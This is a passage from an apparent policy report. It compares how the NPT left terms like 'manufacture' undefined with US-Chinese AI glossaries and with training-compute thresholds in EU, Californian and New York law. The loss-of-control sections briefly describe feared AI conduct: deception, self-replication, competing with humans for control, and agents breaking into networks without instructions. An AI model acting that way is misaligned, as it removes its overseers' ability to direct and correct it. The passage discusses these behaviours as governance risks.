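"Manufacture" was harder to define, because building a bomb takes many steps and most of the early ones also lead towards a power station. Alva Myrdal, the Swedish delegate, compared manufacture to a long ladder and asked on which rung the ban should fall. She said that forbidding only the final assembly would come too late, while policing politicians' thoughts and laboratory research would be difficult and intrusive. She hoped the ban could apply somewhere in the middle.

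William Foster, director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, gave the American answer in 1968, in a written addition to his Senate testimony. He did not offer a comprehensive definition, which the United States thought impossible at the time. As Shaker reproduces it, his answer had these parts:

- Facts showing that an activity's purpose was to acquire a nuclear explosive device would tend to show a violation.
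- Building an experimental prototype would count as manufacture, and so would making "components which would only have relevance to a nuclear explosive device".
- Enriching uranium, or stockpiling fissionable material for a peaceful programme, would not be a violation in itself if the IAEA safeguarded it. (Safeguards are the agency's inspections and accounting.)
- Developing plutonium-fuelled reactors under safeguards, including research on metallic plutonium, was clearly allowed.

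Foster's answer puts the ban high on Myrdal's ladder. A state may make the explosive material, but it may not start turning that material into a device. Switzerland had proposed much the same reading in 1967, and it suited every country that wanted a nuclear industry. Because the test depends on purpose, a suspected state can dispute what its work is for. The example of single-use components matters because a part that is useless outside a bomb is evidence of purpose even without direct knowledge of the state's intentions.

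### The significant quantity

Inspectors cannot measure a state's purpose, so they track its nuclear material. The *NPT Briefing Book* (2019), from the Centre for Science and Security Studies at King's College London, explains that safeguards under the NPT focus on materials, whereas the IAEA's older system also covered facilities. The standard safeguards agreement, which the agency's board approved in 1971, aims at timely detection when a state diverts a "significant quantity" of nuclear material to explosives or "for purposes unknown". Because of that last phrase, the agency only has to find that enough material is missing and need not prove that anyone is building a weapon.

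A significant quantity is the approximate amount with which the IAEA cannot rule out that somebody could make one nuclear explosive. The agency uses these working figures:

| Material | Significant quantity | Traditional goal for detecting a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | Within one month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20 percent or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | Within one month |
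| Low-enriched uranium (under 20 percent) | 75 kg of uranium-235 | Within one year |

Uranium-235 is the isotope that sustains the chain reaction in reactors and bombs. In reactor fuel enriched to 4 percent, 75 kg of it is the amount in 1,875 kg of uranium (75 ÷ 0.04). The plutonium figure allows for losses in manufacture and is larger than the roughly 6 kg in the Nagasaki bomb. Some American physicists have long argued that the figure is too high, because a skilled designer could build a bomb with much less.

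The method works less well at large plants. Suppose a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its instruments are accurate to 1 percent. Its records could then be off by 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, even if nobody has stolen anything. Inspectors at such plants therefore also rely on cameras, seals and more frequent checks.

The significant quantity measures losses and does not limit what a state may hold. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The prohibition on developing, producing, manufacturing, or otherwise acquiring nuclear weapons* puts Japan's stock of separated plutonium at 45.7 tonnes, some of it stored in Britain and France. That is about 5,700 significant quantities, and holding them does not breach the treaty.

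### Nuclear sharing in NATO

In the 1950s the United States began stationing nuclear weapons in NATO countries and training allied crews to use them in a war. It still keeps bombs in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey, under American custody in peacetime. In the 1960s it was also considering a multilateral force, a fleet armed with American missiles and crewed by several NATO members. Moscow wanted above all to stop that fleet, which would have given West Germany a share in nuclear forces.

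Washington and Moscow settled the wording of Articles I and II in private talks that began in 1966. Washington gave up the multilateral force, and in return the text does not mention stationing. Hood (2025), in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's Gordian Knot*, finds that American officials deliberately made the wording ambiguous, hoping to satisfy Moscow while leaving NATO's arrangements intact.

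According to a U.S. Department of State *Memorandum of Conversation* (1967), the West German ambassador, Heinrich Knappstein, asked Foster in January 1967 how the text protected the existing arrangements. Foster replied that the Americans had told the Soviets there would be no deal if they tried to prohibit those arrangements. He said the Soviets disliked the arrangements but understood that the treaty allowed whatever it did not forbid. He also said the word "indirectly" in the ban on transfers was meant to give Moscow psychological reassurance.

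Knappstein also asked why the treaty did not say "warhead", since a warhead needs a carrier to be used as a weapon. Leonard Meeker, the State Department's legal adviser, answered that the term "nuclear weapon" had never included the delivery vehicle. Another official pointed out that nobody called the F-104 fighter a nuclear weapon. On this reading, the allies could own aircraft designed to carry American bombs without receiving any nuclear weapons. Secretary of State Dean Rusk told the Senate the same thing, and according to Shaker, the Soviet side did not object.

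Foster was reassuring a nervous ally, so he had reason to make Soviet acceptance sound firmer than it was. Washington had sent Moscow its interpretation on 28 April 1967, including the claim that the treaty would no longer apply once the allies had decided to go to war. In April 1968 Nicholas Katzenbach, the under secretary of state, wrote internally that the Soviet Union had not endorsed this interpretation and could not be expected to be bound by it. American officials had, however, warned Moscow that a very serious problem would arise if it officially opposed the interpretation.

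Most other governments were not told. The United States published its interpretation eight days after the treaty opened, when 56 states had already signed. Hood cites a Swedish diplomat who confirmed in 1999 that Sweden had signed without knowing about the interpretation.

Mason Willrich, a former lawyer at the American arms control agency whom Shaker cites, thought that a definition like Tlatelolco's, which separates the device from its carrier, might have drawn attention to how much the Soviet Union had conceded to NATO on the sharing arrangements. If he was right, leaving the term undefined was useful to Moscow as well.

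Moscow accepted the understanding only as long as it was convenient. At the treaty's 2015 review conference, the Russian delegate called NATO's nuclear sharing "a blatant violation" of Articles I and II, and Russia repeated the charge in 2022. In 2023 it began moving nuclear weapons to Belarus, and President Putin defended the move by saying that the Americans had done the same for decades. China has called nuclear sharing a form of proliferation, and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of states outside the main military alliances, considers it a clear breach of the treaty.

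NATO governments answer that no "transfer" takes place until control of a weapon changes hands. Hood shows that "transfer" also ordinarily means moving a thing from one place to another, which would cover stationing. She concludes that neither the text nor the negotiating record settles whether stationing, training or joint planning is lawful. She thinks the Americans are wrong about wartime use. The treaty's clause allowing withdrawal in extraordinary events would make little sense if war automatically suspended the treaty, and in 1985 its members agreed that Articles I and II should prevent proliferation "under any circumstances".

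### Did the treaty work because it left the term open?

President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. Three of them, India, Israel and Pakistan, never joined the NPT, and North Korea joined and then announced its withdrawal. Nearly every other state is a member, which makes the treaty an attractive example for anyone who thinks rivals should leave a dangerous term undefined. The arguments for leaving "nuclear weapon" undefined are that a definition would have revealed secrets about bomb design and kept states from signing, and that nobody needed one because safeguards track nuclear material.

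Secrecy is a weak reason for leaving "nuclear weapon" undefined. The United States published its own definition in 1954, and the definition in the Treaty of Tlatelolco doesn't describe how a bomb works. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons also leaves the term undefined, although its supporters have no bomb designs to protect. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor reports that states have a settled understanding of the term, which it sums up, without revealing anything secret, as an explosive device whose effects come mainly from nuclear chain reactions.

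Secrecy is a better argument for leaving "manufacture" undefined. A full list of forbidden components would have given a rough outline of a bomb's design, and in 1968 governments guarded such information closely. They later became less secretive. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which exporting countries formed after India's nuclear explosion, has published control lists since 1992 that include detonators and high-speed electrical switches.

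The claim about signatures has much more support. Moscow would not endorse NATO's arrangements in writing, and Washington would not sign a text that banned them. Peaceful nuclear energy caused a similar deadlock. Jonas and Braunstein (2018) write in *What's Intent Got to Do with It?* that the drafters knew about enrichment and reprocessing (the separation of plutonium from used fuel) but chose not to mention them in Article IV, on peaceful uses, because the nuclear powers were reluctant to recognise a right to either technology. The vague wording let both nuclear and non-nuclear states present the article at home as a victory. But these disputes were about transfers and fuel. Nobody could show that a sentence defining a bomb would have made states refuse to sign, and the delegates agreed almost unanimously that peaceful explosives and weapons were technically the same thing.

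Safeguards made a definition less necessary, because every nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, but they have sometimes failed. Iraq, a member of the treaty, ran a secret enrichment programme alongside its inspected facilities, and inspectors uncovered it only after the 1991 Gulf War. The NPT also bans non-nuclear states from acquiring nuclear explosives, but not from every military use of nuclear material. They may, by arrangement with the IAEA, take uranium for submarine reactors out of normal safeguards. Jonas and Braunstein argue that submarine fuel should not count as a peaceful purpose, but the treaty does not define "peaceful purposes".

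Critics reply that the vagueness let states come close to building a weapon without breaking any stated rule. The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008) describes American officials' warnings in the 1960s that a state could legally reach "nuclear pregnancy" under the treaty, then withdraw and quickly build a bomb. Nuclear Policy 101 (2021) criticizes the negotiators for leaving the right to peaceful energy largely undefined where it concerned making explosive fuel, and for making withdrawal relatively easy.

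This reply is persuasive largely because of the physics of enrichment. According to CSSS, raising uranium from 0.7 to 1 percent uranium-235 may take as much effort as raising it from 10 to 90 percent. A state that lawfully makes reactor fuel has therefore already done a large share of the work for a bomb. North Korea joined the treaty in 1985, separated plutonium, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a device in 2006. It is an imperfect example because it also broke its safeguards obligations. Other states have stopped just short of a weapon and stayed in the treaty.

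A definition of "nuclear weapon" would not have prevented any of this, since nobody disputed that North Korea had tested nuclear weapons. The damaging gaps were in "manufacture" and "peaceful purposes", but the open wording of those terms probably also helped the treaty gain members. It is much harder to show that this wording limited the number of nuclear states, because American and Soviet protection of allies, export controls and the expense of a bomb also kept that number down.

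### Whether AI has a fissile material

Rivals who want to limit dangerous AI work might hope to copy this arrangement, leaving "automated AI research" or "frontier model" loosely defined while inspectors count something physical. They would need something that does for AI what plutonium does for bombs. Plutonium is hard to make, and every nuclear weapon needs either it or highly enriched uranium. The Ban Monitor counts only 15 states with plants that can produce either material. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes slowly, so the IAEA has used the same 8 kg figure for decades. And if a kilogram is missing from the accounts, it remains missing until somebody finds it.

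Advanced computing chips are the nearest counterpart to fissile material, since they are physical, expensive and made by few companies. But a chip looks the same after a month on a forbidden training run, and it can then be used for something else. Counting chips therefore shows what a state could do, while the record of what it did is in logs that the state itself keeps. No known amount of computation corresponds to one dangerous model, and the amount needed for a given ability falls as methods improve.

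Foster's test of purpose would also be harder to apply. Inspectors who found a component with no use outside a bomb could infer what the workshop was for. An automated AI laboratory is made up of coding agents, data and ordinary servers, all of which a software company has too. A state accused of automating its research could say, perhaps truthfully, that it was improving its programming tools.

An "AI incident" involves no material to count, so the closest nuclear model is Article IX, which defines a nuclear-weapon state by an event and a date. That definition worked because a nuclear explosion is hard to hide or mistake for anything else, whereas a company may not know for days that its own AI system has broken into somebody's network.

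The treaty's drafters in 1968 also shared an understanding of what a nuclear weapon was, which no inspection system supplies. Five states had exploded nuclear weapons and two cities had been destroyed, so every delegate could recognise one without a definition. The disputes were about how close a state could come to having a bomb and who controlled it. Automated AI research has no such agreed central example, as the broad and narrow definitions in Field and colleagues' study show. Two governments that left the term undefined could therefore sign in good faith and promise different things.

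## Bilingual glossaries of nuclear and AI terms

Rival states have also defined terms outside treaties, in glossaries. These are easier to produce than arms control agreements because they don't require anyone to give up weapons. The United States and China have worked together on two glossaries of nuclear terms, and since 2023 experts from both countries have been defining AI terms.

### Nuclear terms

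A committee of the US National Academies had been meeting with a group of Chinese arms control scientists since the late 1980s, and in 2008 the two groups published an *English-Chinese, Chinese-English Nuclear Security Glossary*. It translates about 1,000 terms used in discussions of nuclear weapons, nuclear materials and arms control, so that interpreters and negotiators can use the same word each time.

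Agreed translations matter because Chinese and English don't separate safety from security in the same way. Everyday Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both. Nuclear specialists need to distinguish safety, which concerns accidents, from security, which concerns theft and sabotage, so they use another word, *anbao*, for security. AI specialists have no such settled convention. The usual Chinese phrase for "AI safety" also means "AI security", so an American may think a Chinese official is talking about runaway systems when the official means hackers and data leaks.

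Even a correct translation can hide a difference in meaning. The standard Chinese word for "deterrence" is *weishe*, but Chinese military textbooks use it both for discouraging an enemy from acting and for forcing him to act. American theorists usually call the latter "compellence". A Chinese reader who sees MAIM described as a theory of *weishe* may therefore take it for a theory of coercion.

The other nuclear glossary was official. The five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the NPT, often called the P5 because they are also the permanent members of the UN Security Council, set up a working group on nuclear definitions in 2011, led by China. They presented their *Glossary of Key Nuclear Terms* at the treaty's review conference in 2015 and an updated edition in 2022. The five governments accepted one text, so the entries are shared definitions. Many were easy to agree on because the IAEA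 had long ago defined the same terms for its inspectors.

The P5 glossary defines "nuclear weapon", which the NPT had left undefined 47 years earlier, roughly as a weapon assembly that can cause massive destruction through the sudden release of energy from fission, fusion or both. The definition contains nothing useful to a bomb designer. It has since appeared in legal commentary on the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which all five states reject. It has been less useful among the five, because their dispute over NATO's nuclear sharing is mostly about the word "transfer".

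Disarmament campaigners had hoped that the five nuclear-weapon states would discuss smaller arsenals, but four years of work produced a glossary. The campaigners also complained that it was largely technical and that the first edition left out terms that strategists dispute, such as "strategic stability". Its defenders replied that the five states had little practice in discussing nuclear policy together, and that China, which had always been guarded about its forces, was willing to lead this task. The defence is fair, but talking about definitions did not lead to agreement on harder subjects. The 2022 Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference ended without an agreed final document because Russia objected to the text.

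### How Brookings and Tsinghua wrote their AI glossaries

The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a Track II dialogue on AI, meaning unofficial talks between experts and former officials, since October 2019. According to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), they have held 14 rounds, and each side has published three reports on terminology.

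The glossaries began with a practical difficulty. Participants found early on that they could not tell precisely what the other side thought because they had no common definitions of key AI terms, according to the transcript of a January event (Brookings, 2025). A working group on terminology first met by video in August 2023, and, according to Tsinghua CISS, the experts agreed to supply their own explanations of the entries. At the second meeting, they went through 25 entries that appeared on both sides' lists and planned to publish a "joint glossary" (Tsinghua CISS, *CISS Holds the 2nd Meeting of the Terminology Working Group*, 2023).

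At the end of August 2024, the American and Chinese experts published two glossaries instead of a joint one. Each side wrote its own, under nearly the same headings. Brookings (2024) calls them parallel glossaries and explains that American experts compiled and reviewed the American definitions. The two sides probably dropped the joint version because separate texts let them finish without first agreeing on questions such as which autonomous weapons are acceptable.

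Both sides have since added to their lists. According to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025), they met in Munich in February 2025 and exchanged 20 terms about AI risk, and the following month each published its own definitions of nine of them. The American side's nine terms include catastrophic risk, strategic stability and two kinds of escalation. On 20 January 2026 each side added "loss of control", which they had discussed in Dubai two months earlier.

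The two teams share a list of headings, but neither has accepted the other's definitions. Press accounts have overstated their agreement. China Daily, reporting remarks by Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, described the outcome as a "shared glossary" that gives experts from both countries a common framework. In the same article, Dong Ting, a fellow at Tsinghua, more accurately said the work helped the two sides map where their perceptions of risk diverge. The United States and the European Union do keep a single list of AI definitions, but they wrote it as allies. They added 13 terms and revised 24 others in April 2024, according to Nextgov's *US, EU update shared AI taxonomy, unveil new research alliance* (2024).

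Neither glossary is official, but both draw on official sources. Brookings warns that none of its definitions is authoritative and that official policy will supersede them, though the American team took many of its entries from Pentagon directives and dictionaries. Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) draws on the Chinese military's own dictionary, national technical standards and a paper that China submitted to UN talks on autonomous weapons. Its working group includes two professors from the National University of Defense Technology and two retired senior colonels. Each government can learn a good deal about the other's thinking from these texts while remaining free to disown its own side's.

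### Autonomous weapons, human control and clusters

The table sets out five terms for which the two sides give different meanings, and the main reason for the difference.

| Term | American meaning | Chinese meaning | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent cluster or swarm | Robots that coordinate to carry out a task | AI computing hardware under unified control, with "swarm intelligence" as a separate entry | Translation |
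| Autonomous weapon | A weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action, even if an operator could override it | No single definition; "unacceptable" weapons with five listed traits, and "acceptable" ones under human control | Policy |
| Meaningful human control | Informed human decisions, enough information to judge lawfulness, a tested weapon and trained operators | Human confirmation at critical points, including just before a strike | Scope |
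| AI controllability | The ability to understand, regulate and manage a system's decisions and output | Human judgement built in at every stage, so that people can supervise, suspend or stop the system | Scope |
| Loss of control | Humans cannot direct or oversee the system | The system does not operate as humans intended, or humans cannot effectively oversee it and intervene | Scope |

Chinese engineers use the same word, *jiqun*, for a cluster of servers and a swarm of drones. As a result, under the same heading, the Americans wrote about robots and the Chinese quoted a national standard on AI servers and accelerators. If two governments agreed to limit "intelligent clusters", one might send its inspectors to an airfield and the other to a data centre. Comparing glossaries takes little effort and can reveal such gaps, which are easy to close once noticed.

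The Chinese team itself pointed out other mismatches. American officers use "decision point" for the moment when a commander expects to make a key decision. The nearest concept in the Chinese glossary is "decision-making", in which a commander receives orders, works out what his superiors intend and decides what his troops will do. Some translations are correct but unhelpful. The English text defines weapons partly by their use against the enemy's "effective forces", while the Chinese text in Tsinghua CISS's *人工智能术语研究阶段性成果* (2024) uses a standard military phrase that literally means "living strength" and refers to personnel.

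Better translation would not close the gap on autonomous weapons. The Americans quote Pentagon Directive 3000.09, which describes a broad class of weapons and does not condemn it. The Chinese quote their government's UN paper, which separates weapons that states should prohibit from those they should regulate. An unacceptable weapon has all of these traits, and perhaps others, because the paper says the list is not exhaustive:

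- It carries enough force to kill.
- No human intervenes or exercises control at any stage of the mission.
- Nobody can stop it once it starts.
- It kills regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- It learns from its surroundings and extends its own functions beyond what humans predicted.

Suppose a drone searches an area, picks out vehicles by itself and destroys them, but its operator can recall it. It is an autonomous weapon under the American definition, but not an unacceptable one under the Chinese definition, because someone can stop it. Hardly any army would want a weapon with all five traits, since it would be as dangerous to its owner as to the enemy, so a treaty that banned only such weapons would require very little of anyone. The Chinese authors say openly that they chose a narrow definition because general prohibitions could undermine countries' legitimate defence.

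The Chinese definition of "meaningful human control" is stricter than the American one. An air-defence battery in automatic mode fires at incoming missiles faster than its crew could approve each shot. If the crew are well trained, understand the threat and chose to switch the battery on, it could well meet the American definition, which Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre devised in 2015. It would not meet the Chinese one, because nobody confirms the target before each strike. But according to the Chinese entry, the phrase is used by scholars and is not an official military term. The Pentagon requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which the American glossary lists separately. That wording leaves room to argue about what is appropriate.

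These differences could matter soon. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should always control nuclear weapons. Sun Chenghao, who co-wrote the 2026 CISS report, proposes extending the principle to other strategic systems and suggests that Track II talks begin working out its definition and scope. The two meanings of human control differ little for a nuclear launch that a president must order, but an automated missile defence could count as under human control by one meaning and not by the other.

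The American and Chinese definitions of "controllability" differ in a subtler way. The American entry requires people to understand how a system reaches its decisions, and a separate entry on "governability" covers the ability to switch off a misbehaving system. The Chinese entry defines controllability as another name for human control and includes the power to suspend or terminate a system, along with legal standards and accountability. A large language model with a reliable off switch could meet much of the Chinese definition even if nobody understands its internal workings. Under the American definitions, it would be governable but not fully controllable. If both governments promised to keep AI "controllable", the Americans could expect research into how models reason while the Chinese concentrated on supervision and emergency shutdown.

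### Loss of control

Loss of control is the term closest to the fears behind MAIM. Li Qiang, a specialist in military law, wrote the Chinese entry, Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025). He acknowledges that Chinese literature has no established definition of the term for AI, so he derives one from the meaning of control. By his definition, control is lost when the system does not do what humans intended, or when humans can no longer supervise it and intervene.

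Because he joins the two with "or", his definition is much broader than the American one. It would cover a delivery drone that a software fault sends to the wrong street, even if its pilot brings it back a minute later, because the drone has failed to operate as intended and the definition sets no minimum severity. The Americans would see no loss of control, since the pilot could direct the drone throughout. Li also lists the spread through AI of knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, which terrorists might exploit. An American would normally call that misuse, because the chatbot that helped the terrorist may have done exactly what its user asked.

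The two sides agree about the worst case. The American entry lists deception, self-improvement and self-replication as possible causes of losing control. Li quotes the *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, issued by a Chinese standards body in 2025, which describes an AI that obtains resources, copies itself, develops self-awareness and competes with humans for control. The framework is better evidence of official Chinese thinking than the professor's impression of social media that Field and colleagues recorded, but it doesn't show how likely Chinese leaders think such an outcome is or how soon they expect it.

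Li also discusses two tests, absent from the American entry, that international courts have used to decide whether a state controlled an armed group. Under the "effective control" test, the state must have ordered the particular act. Under the "overall control" test, it is enough that the state funded, trained or equipped the group and helped to organize, coordinate or plan its military actions. Li thinks both tests could apply by analogy to AI systems. The choice of test would matter if a company's agents broke into a foreign network without instructions. A developer that had trained the agents and planned their work would probably have overall control of them but not effective control, because nobody had ordered the break-in.

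His entry is in both languages, and at least one sentence changes in translation. In English, developers "will be required to conduct regular testing" for the risk of losing control. In Chinese, developers conduct regular tests, with no stated requirement. Chinese policy documents often leave obligations implicit, so the translator may simply have spelled this one out, but an American reader could still conclude that China has announced compulsory testing.

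### Catastrophic risk and strategic stability

The American experts define catastrophic risk as the risk of an event that would permanently harm at least 20 percent of a nation's population, or immediately make at least half of its infrastructure or livable environment unusable. Their definition of existential risk applies the same percentages to the whole world.

The figures come from Cold War nuclear planning. Brookings cites a book by Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, who worked for Defense Secretary Robert McNamara in the 1960s. McNamara's department estimated that the United States could deter a Soviet attack if it could still destroy roughly a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry in retaliation. The planners were estimating how much destruction would deter a government from starting a war, not how much harm AI must do to count as a catastrophe.

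At today's populations, the 20 percent threshold is about 68 million people in the United States (0.2 × 340 million) and about 280 million in China (0.2 × 1.4 billion). An engineered disease that killed 30 million Americans would not reach it on deaths alone. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses the same phrase, "catastrophic risk", for incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than a billion dollars of damage. An American official who warned Beijing of a "catastrophic risk" would therefore have to say which definition he meant, even before anyone translated the phrase.

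Chinese official language on the worst dangers does not specify a number of deaths. The framework that Li quotes refers to risks that could threaten "the survival and development of humanity", and "development" could cover damage that leaves everyone alive. The difference in wording also partly reflects policy. A commentary from Tsinghua CISS treats "existential risks" and "frontier models" as American vocabulary that draws attention to Silicon Valley's systems and makes its companies essential partners in controlling them. It argues that China prefers to call AI safety a global public good that a few nations should not monopolize. A Chinese official may therefore avoid the phrase "existential risk" without doubting that the danger exists.

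The two sides disagree about strategic stability in a similar way, and have for much longer. The American entry defines it as a temporary condition in which neither side has a rational incentive to use military force first against the other. This is broader than the older nuclear meaning, which concerned the incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons, but it leaves out arms races, which many theorists include.

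In Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States*, a Chinese technical expert uses "strategic stability" in a sense close to the original nuclear theory. He and like-minded scholars study how nuclear forces, missile defences and cyber operations affect stability, but he admits that their school has less influence in academia. Chinese diplomats use the term much more loosely. In a 2016 joint statement, China and Russia argued that strategic stability depended on political conduct, such as respect for other countries' interests, as well as on military factors.

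Under the American wording, covert sabotage of a data centre, which MAIM predicts rivals will use, may not count as "military force". Two states could then ruin each other's training runs and their relationship would still qualify as strategically stable, though a Chinese diplomat using the broader political meaning would hardly call it that.

### Training compute, frontier models and automated research

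The glossaries have no American or Chinese entry for training compute, frontier model or automated AI research. The American list describes the life cycle of an AI system, including training, but gives no way to measure the computation used in training. The Chinese entry on AI clusters identifies the right kind of hardware but sets no quantity. The American definition of loss of control includes "self-improvement" without explaining it.

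The omission arose because the experts chose most of their headings in 2023 for a discussion of military AI, two years before *Superintelligence Strategy* made automated research a possible reason for sabotage. They therefore defined drones, munitions and chains of command with some care. They have since moved closer to the newer subjects. In the 2026 CISS report, Lu Chuanying describes artificial general intelligence as a general-purpose system that can learn, reason and adapt across fields. He also argues that its technical path and timing are uncertain, which makes it a poor candidate for a precise entry.

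"Frontier model" may be hard to add to a glossary for a different reason. If Chinese experts regard it as an American label for American companies' products, writing their own definition would mean accepting a category they did not choose. American experts could have the same objection to terms that Chinese officials prefer. The two governments already differ over terms, as Washington now favours "super intelligence" while Beijing keeps to "AI".

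### What glossaries have achieved

Most of the evidence that these glossaries prevent misunderstanding comes from people who helped write them and have good reason to value the work. Misunderstandings that were avoided also leave no record. Still, the text on clusters could plausibly help an interpreter, and an American official could learn from Li's entry that a Chinese report of "loss of control" may refer to an ordinary malfunction.

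The glossaries' other product, a list of disagreements, is easier to examine. Comparing the entries on autonomous weapons quickly shows that a ban could mean a great deal in Washington and almost nothing in Beijing. A joint text might have concealed this, because its drafters would have looked for a sentence both sides could sign. Parallel definitions leave each side's position intact, so they are often better than a compromise for learning what a rival thinks.

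Glossaries can also make a warning clearer. A state could use the other side's published definition, or say which part of it applies. An American message about "loss of control" could specify that humans can no longer oversee the system, a meaning both entries cover, so that Chinese officials don't apply their broader definition. They would still have no obligation to accept the warning, and the experts who wrote the entry may have little influence over the officials who receive the warning.

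These definitions are poorly suited to setting limits, because nobody has promised to act on them and either team can revise its own without asking the other. Brookings describes its glossary as a living document. An inspector could not rely on a text that one party may change during an inspection, and a government accused of cheating could answer that it had never agreed to the definition.

Some parallel entries are close enough that the two sides could turn them into a common text. Both sides define an unmanned system, in almost the same words, as an electro-mechanical system that uses its power to carry out missions with no operator aboard. The American entry excludes missiles, but the same glossary elsewhere defines a guided missile as an unmanned vehicle, a conflict noted in its footnotes. Both definitions of loss of control cover an AI system that humans can no longer oversee. Negotiators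 could adopt that overlap as a shared definition and list malfunctions and misuse separately as still in dispute.

In May 2026 the two presidents agreed to start an official dialogue on AI, and the newsletter aisafetychina reported that a scholar at CISS wanted it to cover terminology and risk frameworks. China proposed common risk terms in September. To produce a shared glossary, officials would have to agree on one text, as the P5 did, and the P5's experience suggests they would finish the technical entries first. They have some incentive to leave automated AI research until last, because any definition precise enough to be useful would also describe what their own countries' laboratories are doing.

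## Defining training compute

The American and Chinese glossaries have no entry for training compute, although it is the AI term to which two governments could most easily attach a number. Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it performs well. Training compute is the amount of arithmetic this takes, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers stored in a form of scientific notation. Developers now use more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train some of the largest models. FLOP/s is a measure of speed, the number of operations per second.

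### Estimating the total

Developers don't count operations one by one. They multiply four numbers:

training compute = chips × peak operations per second × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the average share of its peak speed that a chip reaches. It is well below 100 percent, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 chips for 90 days (7,776,000 seconds) at 35 percent utilization, and each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100:

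100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The European Commission (2025) uses this formula in its guidelines on the EU's AI Act, and also accepts an estimate based on the model. For some "dense" large language models, which use all their parameters on every token (a short piece of text), the estimate is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. Each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model reads a token, and about four more when the training software calculates a correction. A dense model with 3.8 billion parameters that trains on 3.3 trillion tokens therefore needs about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

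An inspector could count the chips and look up their speed, but the other figures come from the developer's records, and small differences in them matter. At 50 percent utilization, which the Commission assumes in its own examples, the 90-day run comes to 3.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Rival states could avoid disputes over utilization by counting every chip as running at full speed. The run would then count as 7.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly three times the real figure. SALT II's type rule similarly overstated the number of MIRV launchers to avoid disputes.

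The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30 percent, so a developer that reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP may have used as much as 1.04 × 10²⁵. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft AI treaty from MIRI, cites the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 as a precedent for numerical limits. That treaty capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, though neither superpower could measure the other's explosions exactly. The two governments agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. In the 1980s the United States still accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit, and scientists disagreed about how to convert seismic readings into kilotons. A compute limit would need a similar allowance for error and might lead to similar disputes.

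### Thresholds in law

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model whose developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it is presumed to pose "systemic risk". The developer must notify the Commission, which since August 2026 has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission also treats 10²³ FLOP as one sign that a model is general-purpose. According to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the Commission first proposed 10²² and raised the figure after a public consultation.

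The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, adaptable model that took more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations" to train, a threshold ten times the EU's. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses nearly the same wording and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

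These laws require companies to disclose information and manage risks, but none caps the compute a developer may use. A state that miscounts compute under a deterrence arrangement might invite sabotage rather than the fine a company risks, so its officials would need to know much more precisely what to include.

### What belongs in the total

The table compares three answers. The column for MIRI's draft covers only the articles that define training and limit it.

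| Choice | EU guidelines | California and New York | MIRI's draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number precision | Every operation counts once | Every operation counts once | Converted to a 16-bit equivalent, or counted as performed, whichever is higher |
| Post-training | Included | Included | Separate, lower limit |
| Synthetic data | Included unless publicly accessible | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
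| Distillation | Leaves out the original model's training | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Merged or continued runs | Includes the compute behind all the weights used | Includes the original run and the developer's later changes | Treats later training as post-training |
| Failed runs and experiments | Mostly left out | Not mentioned | Includes large searches that update a model's parameters |

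A count of training compute depends on how it treats number precision. Computers can store a number in 32, 16 or 8 bits. Shorter numbers are less exact, but a chip can process about twice as many of them each time the length halves, and the lost precision does little harm in much of training. Suppose a developer performs 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations in 8-bit arithmetic. The Commission counts them all, which puts the model over the EU's threshold. Converting them to 16-bit equivalents would halve the total to 6 × 10²⁴, below the threshold. Scher and colleagues use the higher figure, so a developer cannot lower its count by switching formats.

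Post-training includes reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training software reinforces the attempts that score well. The MIRI draft sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training because, by its authors' estimate, developers had already trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025 and had published many of them. A treaty can't undo that training, but it can forbid large additions to it. The draft's definitions don't make clear whether a state could do five post-training runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP on the same model, each within the limit.

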